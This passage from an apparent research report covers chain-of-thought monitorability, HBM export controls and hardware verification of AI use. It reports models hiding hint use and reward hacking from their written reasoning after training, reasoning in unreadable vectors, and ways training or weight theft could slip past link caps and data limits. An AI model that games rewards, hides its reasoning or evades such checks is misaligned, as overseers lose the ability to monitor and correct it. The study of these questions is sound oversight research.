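The third premise therefore holds only for problems of intermediate difficulty. A small model needs to write out its reasoning to solve problems with two swaps, while a larger one often doesn't. Every model in the test needed to do so for problems with four swaps, so a smaller model gave a monitor no advantage there. The rise in models' ability to solve problems without writing suggests that this intermediate range moves towards harder problems as models improve.

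### Small models that reason at length

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announces the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, comes closest to testing the whole argument. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or predict whether the model's output has some property, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading.

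The score, G-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, making them deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with equal scores on ability tests.

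In general, a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor. OpenAI also considered the case where the larger model used the extra compute to reason for longer. The smaller model was still easier to monitor, though slightly less capable. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what is given up by choosing the more monitorable option.

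This is direct evidence for the argument, but it comes from a single series of models. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might be worse on other tasks. The larger models also had more layers and did more arithmetic per token, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer only adds experts, which is the change that extra memory most easily allows.

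Later work agrees only in part. According to Xin, the 2026 benchmark *MonitorBench* found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable, though this tendency is weaker when the factors that decide the answer also shape the intermediate reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often depend less on the reasoning they write. When Bentham and colleagues later adjusted a similar test to account for models' preference for particular answer options, small models looked much less unfaithful to their written steps.

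Xin's own results show the opposite trend on problems that require writing out the steps. Suppose the boxes start as ABCD and the model must swap 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, so the correct states are BACD and then BADC. Xin would replace the first state with a wrong one, such as CABD, and let the model continue. If it answers CADB, it has relied on the altered text. The Qwen3 models relied on the altered text 16 to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100% at 14 billion.

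Part of this rise reflects skill, since a model that can't track swaps can't carry an error forward correctly either. But reliance still increased with size when Xin counted only problems the model had solved correctly before the edit. The studies are compatible if larger models need text less often but use it more consistently when they do.

### The memory cost of long reasoning

A small model that reasons at length saves memory on weights but spends it on the KV cache. The chips reread the whole cache at every step, so the total they read for an answer grows with the square of its length:

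cache reads ≈ bytes per token × (tokens written)² / 2

Take the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1 on a 72-GPU rack with 5,760 conversations, each with a very short prompt:

| Tokens written | Share of weight reads | Cache reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 117 GB | 70 GB | 187 GB |
| 20,000 | 1,167 GB | 7,027 GB | 8,194 GB |

Generating ten times as much text requires reading about 44 times as much data from memory. The user also waits longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

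Memory limits thus encourage developers to build small models, which need to write out more reasoning, but also to shorten that reasoning. OpenAI warns that limits on reasoning time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less, and in its tests longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. As with reinforcement learning, the balance depends on the hardware. Developers have more reason to shrink the model when they use a small server and more reason to shorten the reasoning when they use a rack.

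### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Developers can also move some of the reasoning out of the text by using a looped model, which runs each token through the same layers several times. Using 30 layers four times gives the depth of 120 layers with the weights of 30. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays, via TechCrunch, a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use such a technique, called "recurrent depth".

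Looping saves memory capacity but not bandwidth. The weights are too large to stay on the processor, so the chips generally must reread them for each loop. If every layer ran four times and the caches stayed the same size, the earlier limit of 29 trillion parameters for GB200 racks at 80 tokens per second would fall to about 7 trillion. It would fall further if each loop stored its own keys and values. Looping therefore suits companies that have plenty of bandwidth for the size of their model and spare computing power.

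A second approach, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, feeds the model's final internal vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if nobody can read these vectors, opaque depth grows in proportion to their number. For Gemma 3 27B, a thousand vectors would raise the bound on opaque depth from about 12,000 to nearly 12 million.

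In an ordinary transformer, each vector still takes a full pass and adds an entry to the cache, so the method saves memory only if the model needs fewer vectors than it would need words. It is plausible that fewer would be enough, because a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers can hold more than 100,000 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that such vectors may not be entirely opaque, since interpretability tools might translate them back into words.

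Text diffusion models reduce memory reads by drafting many tokens at once, so the chips apply each weight they read to many tokens. The models then revise the drafts over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, over 48 rounds, one such model has 28.6 times the opaque depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

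The result depends almost entirely on what counts as readable, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a standard for this. One condition is that training must not treat the tokens as continuous values and backpropagate through them, because that could turn them into a code that only looks like language.

Some memory-saving designs add little hidden reasoning. A recurrent layer, which carries a summary from token to token, can add serial steps with every token. Kimi K3's linear attention also carries a table forward, but each update only multiplies the table and adds to it. A circuit can combine such updates in pairs, so the added depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest possible circuit of reasonable size, so by their definition K3's smaller cache makes its reasoning only slightly less readable.

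### Does the text reflect the computation?

The fourth premise can fail even when a model writes a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a citation of an authority or an apparent leak of the grader's answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model mentioned the hint.

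A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), classifies the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Reading the reasoning reduced that to about one in eight. However, Young searched for keywords, and a model can repeat a word from a hint without explaining that the hint decided its answer. The figures may therefore overstate how much the reasoning reveals.

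*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge two other properties: legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored high on both when tested on difficult benchmarks. But clear and complete reasoning may still not be how the model reached its answer, and the method isn't designed to catch a model that is deliberately evasive.

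Xin's edits provide stronger evidence that the text matters, because changing it changed the answer, but they don't rule out other computation alongside the text. Xin also tested only one artificial task, with the Qwen3 models' long-reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not hold for frontier models working on open-ended problems.

### Model size and training method

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative without making the model any larger. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which this happened after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the example to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

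*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run unconnected to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in a frontier model.

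Reinforcement learning doesn't always do such damage. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. The company says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, and it has committed to reporting monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability itself an objective of post-training.

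Training also mattered more than size in other measurements. Young found that training method and model family were better predictors than parameter count of how often models acknowledged hints. OpenAI tested how well models can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and additional post-training reduced it. Cheng reports that even less capable Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models, so a developer's methods can matter more than a difference in ability.

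Xin's task is a partial exception. Post-training made little difference to how much Qwen3 models relied on their written steps, except at one size, where it also made the model much better at the task. Post-training seems to affect what a model discloses more than whether it needs written steps for a long serial calculation.

Model size therefore affects readability, but probably less than training method does. The best evidence that size matters is OpenAI's comparison of models with equal ability, and the effect applies mainly to problems that a large model can solve silently and a small one can't. Memory limits have an even weaker effect, because they restrict total parameters, while hidden reasoning depends more on layers and loops. A developer could keep a model small enough for an eight-GPU server and still make its reasoning unreadable by misplacing a training penalty or letting the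 model reason in vectors.

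## Can governments restrain AI by controlling memory chips?

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. So a government that wants to limit another country's AI has only a few suppliers to watch, and buyers have few alternatives. HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components for American AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

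The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024, and later added limits based on the memory bandwidth of finished chips. Most of the evidence on whether such controls work comes from these rules.

### A slow chip with fast memory

Earlier American export rules mainly restricted chips by their arithmetic speed. They use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it works on. Under the 2023 rules, exporters needed a licence to send China data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with high performance for their area.

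NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to stay below these limits. By the commonly reported specifications, it has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic but more memory and more bandwidth:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Batch at which arithmetic takes as long as reading weights | 37 | 295 |
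| Largest model for servers of eight chips, at 80 tokens per second | 1.6 trillion parameters | 1.4 trillion parameters |

The last row uses the earlier bound on total parameters, without rounding to whole servers. By that measure, the H20 can serve slightly larger models than the H100.

Suppose a company runs Llama 3 70B on a single chip, with 8-bit weights and conversations of 8,000 tokens. Each conversation's cache takes 1.3 GB. With the weights loaded, an H20 has room for 19 conversations and an H100 for 7. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read the weights and caches, so each user receives about 42 tokens per second. But the H20 produces about 800 tokens per second in total, and the H100 about 300.

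The H100 is much faster at prefill. At full rated speed, it reads an 8,000-token prompt in 0.6 seconds, while the H20 takes 3.8. It also does better when a company spreads a model over many chips and runs large batches, because arithmetic starts to limit the H20's speed at a batch size of only 37. Pretraining would take nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s. A limit on arithmetic alone therefore restricts pretraining much more than it restricts answering users or generating text for reinforcement learning.

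### The American rules since 2024

In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended its export controls to memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send China any memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this limit. The H100's stacks each deliver about 670 GB per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or three times the limit. The bureau limited bandwidth per unit area because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

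The rule also covers HBM that foreign companies make with American technology, so it can reach SK Hynix and Samsung. Officials normally refuse applications to supply Chinese companies. American and allied companies can still send HBM with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China that such companies own and operate, as long as they track it. The rule doesn't cover HBM already attached to a processor, because separate limits apply to processors. The H20, with its 96 GB of HBM, therefore remained legal to sell.

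In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA disclosed this in a securities filing, which mentions the risk that the chips could end up in a supercomputer. The filing gives no bandwidth figures, but the H20's memory bandwidth implies a threshold of about 4 TB per second. According to Fortune (2025), the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 chip, and NVIDIA expected a charge of $5.5 billion. The Decoder reported that within months the government moved to let NVIDIA sell the H20 again.

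In December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials now consider applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*:

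| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | case by case |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | case by case |
| GPU in a GB200 rack | about 40,000 | 8,000 GB/s | normally refused |

An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what American customers have received. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay American orders.

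The bandwidth limit applies to each chip. The rule doesn't limit memory capacity or the speed of the links between chips, though exporters must report both. An operator can therefore join eight H200s into a server that reads memory at 38 TB per second. The size of the model a company can serve depends on the combined bandwidth of all the linked chips, so a per-chip limit restricts it only indirectly.

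Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

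Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H200s, or 300 of the GPUs in GB200 racks. At 40% of their rated speed, either group could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, but only about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations that McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Three hundred GPUs would fill about four racks, and by the earlier calculation two racks can serve a model with 27 trillion parameters. So a Chinese company could still use a very large model through a foreign data centre without triggering this requirement, but it couldn't offer the model to a mass market.

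The November requirement for data centres doesn't apply to HBM sold separately, which remains under the December 2024 rule.

### Stockpiles, domestic memory and smuggling

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, had stockpiled a large amount of foreign HBM. Most of it came from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. According to The Decoder's account of its figures, the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips and would run out by the end of 2025. It may have lasted longer, since Epoch AI still counts stockpiled foreign HBM among Huawei's sources for 2026.

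Chinese HBM production has apparently been slower than expected. The same SemiAnalysis team projected that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, would produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese manufacturers could supply about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. In January, Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3, the generation used in the H100, that year. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so outsiders can't be sure how much it can get.

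The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in the H200. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and The Investor notes that the Korean companies have since moved on to HBM4. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of its output that works, at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT has to start two to four times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

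Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's near-term production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory. With only Chinese HBM, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. These estimates are the best evidence that the HBM control has had a large effect, though American limits on chipmaking equipment also hold back Chinese manufacturers.

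Smuggled chips make up for part of the shortage. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, about as much computing capacity as the earlier forecast calculation assumed for a leading American company at the end of 2025. Part of its evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sends them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious, because shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and only AI servers cost that much, according to the paper.

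The controls can still have an effect despite smuggling. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for B300 systems had surged to $2.8 million, and that NVIDIA was requiring its cloud partners to reserve 51% of capacity for customers outside China. The high black-market price suggests buyers can't get as many chips as they want.

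### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, each with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB per second of bandwidth by the usual estimates. Together they have 49 TB of memory and can read about 1,230 TB per second, more than twice as much as a GB200 rack. If 4-bit weights filled half the memory and caches the rest, the system could serve a model with 49 trillion parameters at up to 75 tokens per second, assuming three tokens per pass. Communication delays would reduce that speed, but the system is still large enough for any model a Chinese company has released.

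But the approach needs a lot of HBM. Each Ascend 910C has eight stacks, so one cluster uses 3,072 stacks, while a GB200 rack uses 576. The 2 million stacks that the SemiAnalysis team projected for CXMT would be enough for about 650 clusters. Together they could read about 800,000 TB per second, roughly 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips shipped since 2022. With a memory shortage, China could therefore still run very large models, but far fewer copies of them.

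### Did memory limits shape Chinese models?

One common view is that Chinese developers sized their models for older eight-GPU servers, which can serve about a trillion parameters at a tolerable speed. In this view, they kept active parameters low because they lacked the computing power to train and run denser models. Kimi K2, with a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active, fits this view well.

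Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so one trillion was not a firm limit. Its weights fit on two eight-H200 servers, and reading them in a pipeline would take about 41 milliseconds. If the model produced three tokens per pass, each user would receive at most 74 tokens per second. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of 1.8 tokens per pass, the maximum would be about 44. It is therefore possible to serve K3 on hardware that American rules may allow into China, though larger domains would suit it better.

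Chinese companies are also adapting to other chips. Donghai Securities, in a report cited by Chang, describes the new trillion-parameter models as fully adapted to Chinese hardware. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 wrote low-level software for both the H200 and a chip from "an alternative vendor".

The models' results are the strongest evidence that memory controls don't greatly limit ability. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. Export controls don't restrict Amazon's access to chips, so hardware is clearly not the only thing that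 determines a model's rank.

A short gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap with smuggled chips, rented data centres or distillation from American models. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies use internally.

Chinese companies also seem to lack chips to serve the models they have. According to the headline of the 虎嗅网 article that gave K3.1 Pro's price, Moonshot wants everything but has limited chips. A shortage could also help explain why that price is so far above the estimated serving cost.

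### How much would tighter controls achieve?

The case for controlling memory is strongest where the danger depends on how many copies of a model can run. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the HBM rule partly by the risk of mass surveillance, which requires a model to process enormous amounts of text and video and is therefore directly limited by a shortage of memory bandwidth. The bureau also mentioned cyberattacks and the risk of AI helping people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. A single copy of a capable model might be enough for some of these, and 16 H200s can run K3. No plausible export control would keep so few chips out of a large country.

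Memory controls can still slow the development of better models, because a company with little memory bandwidth can do less reinforcement learning and run fewer experiments. This effect is harder to measure than the number of chips, and the short gap between Chinese and American models suggests it has been moderate so far.

Critics argue that shortages push Chinese developers towards more efficient designs. DeepSeek did adapt its router to the slower links of the H800, as described earlier. But in May 2024, before the HBM rule existed, it introduced latent attention, which greatly shrinks caches. Companies with plenty of chips also want smaller caches, because they reduce costs. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can adopt them. If everyone's models need half as much memory, everyone can run twice as many copies, and the country with more chips keeps its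 advantage.

The controls could also speed up China's efforts to make its own memory. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, reports that CXMT has turned to custom three-dimensional memory because it can't buy some of the tools for HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese companies are developing their own tools for assembling HBM stacks. But China had sought independence in chips for decades before the controls, so they can explain only part of this effort.

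Selling H200s to China would reduce the shortage and the incentive to replace American suppliers, but it would also undo much of what the HBM rule achieves. For every million H200s that American customers received, the January terms would allow up to 500,000 for China. Together, those 500,000 chips could read 2.4 million TB per second from memory, three times as much as all the Ascend chips that 2 million CXMT stacks could equip. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. That preference gives the US government some influence for now, whether it sells chips or withholds them.

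Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030. The main limit would then be the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which Epoch expects to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's. Tighter limits on equipment could prolong the shortage, because CXMT still depends on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan, according to AI Frontiers.

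None of these rules is meant to slow AI everywhere. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says the November rule will help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Since nearly all HBM already goes into AI chips, a stack that Huawei can't buy probably ends up in an American company's chip instead. To reduce the total amount of AI in use, governments would have to limit how much HBM the three producers make or sell to anyone. That would hold back American companies too, and South Korea would have to agree, since SK Hynix and Samsung are based there.

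## Could limits built into hardware or law separate permitted AI uses from forbidden ones?

Export controls limit who can get AI chips. Some proposals would let people keep their chips but limit what they do with them, for example by allowing a data centre to run models for users but not to train a new one. The chips do the same kinds of arithmetic in both cases, so an inspector has to look elsewhere for differences, such as in the traffic between chips, the contents of their memory or the data that leaves the building. Some laws instead set thresholds for the total arithmetic used in training.

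### Limits on links between chips

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to each other and only a slow connection to anything outside. Such a group could serve a model but couldn't usefully join other groups in a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more flexible version, in which each chip would check the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips each one may connect to.

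These limits could work because copies of a model have to exchange corrections to their weights during training, while copies that answer users can run independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates the difference for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s (a kilobyte, or KB, is a thousand bytes):

- Training: 405 billion corrections × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds per step = 131 GB per second
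- Serving: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 KB per second

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much network traffic as inference, but developers can narrow the gap. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before it exchanges corrections with the others, and developers can also compress the corrections. The paper assumes that pods could exchange data a hundredth as often and send a hundredth as much each time, which would reduce the traffic to 13 MB per second. It suggests capping traffic at 125 KB per second, so that even this kind of training would take about 100 times as long. Loading Llama 405B into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so the network equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours.

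In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype with four GPUs in two servers. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second during training and about 10 KB per second when a model answered text questions. Image generation reached 700 KB per second, not far below their proposed cap of 1 MB per second. Training with DiLoCo, in which the servers exchanged updates every 500 steps, reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. It still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which were easy to detect.

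However, they didn't combine DiLoCo with compression. Suppose pods training Llama 405B exchanged corrections every 500 steps, or 52 minutes, and compressed them 100-fold to 8.1 GB. At 1 MB per second, each exchange would take 2.3 hours, so training would be less than three times slower. At 125 KB per second, it would be about 21 times slower. It is uncertain whether this would work for a frontier model. Exchanging corrections every 500 steps worked well for a model with 150 million parameters but less well for one with 1.1 billion, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning.

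Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype also relies on software that the operator runs and could easily falsify. A real system would need tamper-resistant network equipment, cameras and inspections. O'Gara and colleagues add that an operator who compromised only a few devices could use them to carry corrections between pods.

### Pods that can serve large models

Large sparse models need many closely linked chips, so regulators couldn't make the pods very small. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) measured one exchange between experts at 17.65 microseconds on fast links and 151.8 microseconds on a slower data-centre network. A link capped at 125 KB per second would be much slower than either, so the whole model would have to fit inside one pod.

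But a pod large enough for such models can also train models by itself. By the earlier arithmetic, the 72 GPUs in one GB200 rack could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about nine months. Google's largest domain has 9,216 chips. If each does about as much arithmetic as a GPU in a GB200 rack, one domain could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in three months, which is more than it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A cap on the size of pods could prevent such training where a cap on links between them would not, but it would require Google to divide up its existing systems.

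Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for this approach. Separate pods can generate a model's attempts, and only the text has to leave the pods. The developer then has to send updated weights back to them, which would take 75 days for all of Llama 405B at the lower cap. But with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, an update might contain a thousandth as many numbers and take less than two hours. An operator could also send a complete set of new weights whenever the equipment allowed a fast transfer. Link limits might therefore stop large pretraining runs but still allow reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that reinforcement learning and LoRA might evade the limits, but tested neither.

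### Re-running samples of work

An operator could instead keep records of everything its chips do, and an inspector could re-run a random sample. Inference is hard to check this way mainly because models choose tokens partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer, though tiny rounding differences between chips still change some tokens.

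*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for these differences. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the test could tell a 4-bit version of a model from the declared version almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A variant that also compares compressed records of the model's intermediate values needed only two tokens.

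Checking an answer takes much less chip time than generating it, because the inspector's chips can process the finished text all at once, as in prefill. Checking only a random sample of answers reduces the chip time further. If an inspector re-runs one answer in 10,000 and every check is reliable, an operator who falsifies 46,000 answers has a 99% chance of being caught.

The inspector needs access to the model and the prompts, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Rinberg and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs could remove the need for this access, but take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models like Llama 2. The alternative is a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, and nobody has yet shown that rival governments would accept one.

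Re-running also can't show what an operator plans to do with the text. A reinforcement-learning attempt is ordinary inference until the developer uses it to update the weights. The inspector therefore has to know about all the work, including any the operator hasn't declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to record a short fingerprint of all the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and detect any substitution because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

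### Checking what is in memory

An operator could still hide a model or training data in memory between declared jobs. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to rule this out. An inspector sends a seed, and the operator's chips fill their memory with values calculated from it. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are correct, the chips must have stored those values, leaving no room for anything else.

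Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200s that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack, would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4% of the tray's time without disks and 14% with them. The company expects less than 1 GiB to remain unwiped, which is far too little for a frontier model but enough for a 4-bit model with two billion parameters. An inspector would have to wipe every connected device at once. Otherwise, the operator could move hidden data from one to another.

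*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested quicker checks that don't require trusted hardware. In one, the GPU runs calculations on data that should be in its own memory. If the answer comes back slowly, the data is probably elsewhere. The paper describes these measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

Repeated snapshots of memory could in principle distinguish serving from training, including reinforcement learning, because a model's weights change only when someone trains it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this idea but says it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be. One possibility is a secure processor beside each chip, in a box that destroys the chip if opened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that such processors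 issue verifiable "receipts" for the work their chips do. Developing these processors would take a few years, and chips sold in the meantime would lack them.

Such hardware could also enforce licences. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that do a set amount of work, measured in clock cycles or memory transfers, before they need a new licence. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of an operator who failed an inspection. But such a licence limits how much work a chip does, so the regulator would need another way to find out what the chip was doing.

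### Limits on data leaving a data centre

A thief or a hostile government that copied a model's weights could run the model without any of these restrictions. In 2024, Greenblatt proposed making the weights harder to copy by capping how much data can leave a data centre. Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include such limits, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

A model with 2.8 trillion 4-bit parameters, like Kimi K3, has about 1.4 TB of weights. Preliminary work cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a thief could compress weights to about one bit per parameter and retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. That would leave 0.35 TB to copy:

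| Cap on outgoing data | 1.4 TB | Compressed to 0.35 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 3.2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 32 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 3.5 years | 324 days |

The cap on outgoing data has to leave room for answers to users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU produces about 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack sends out about 1.4 MB of text per second. A thief using all of that capacity would need 11 days to copy 1.4 TB, or less than three hours at a site with 100 such racks. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap, but a cap alone protects a small site much better than a large one.

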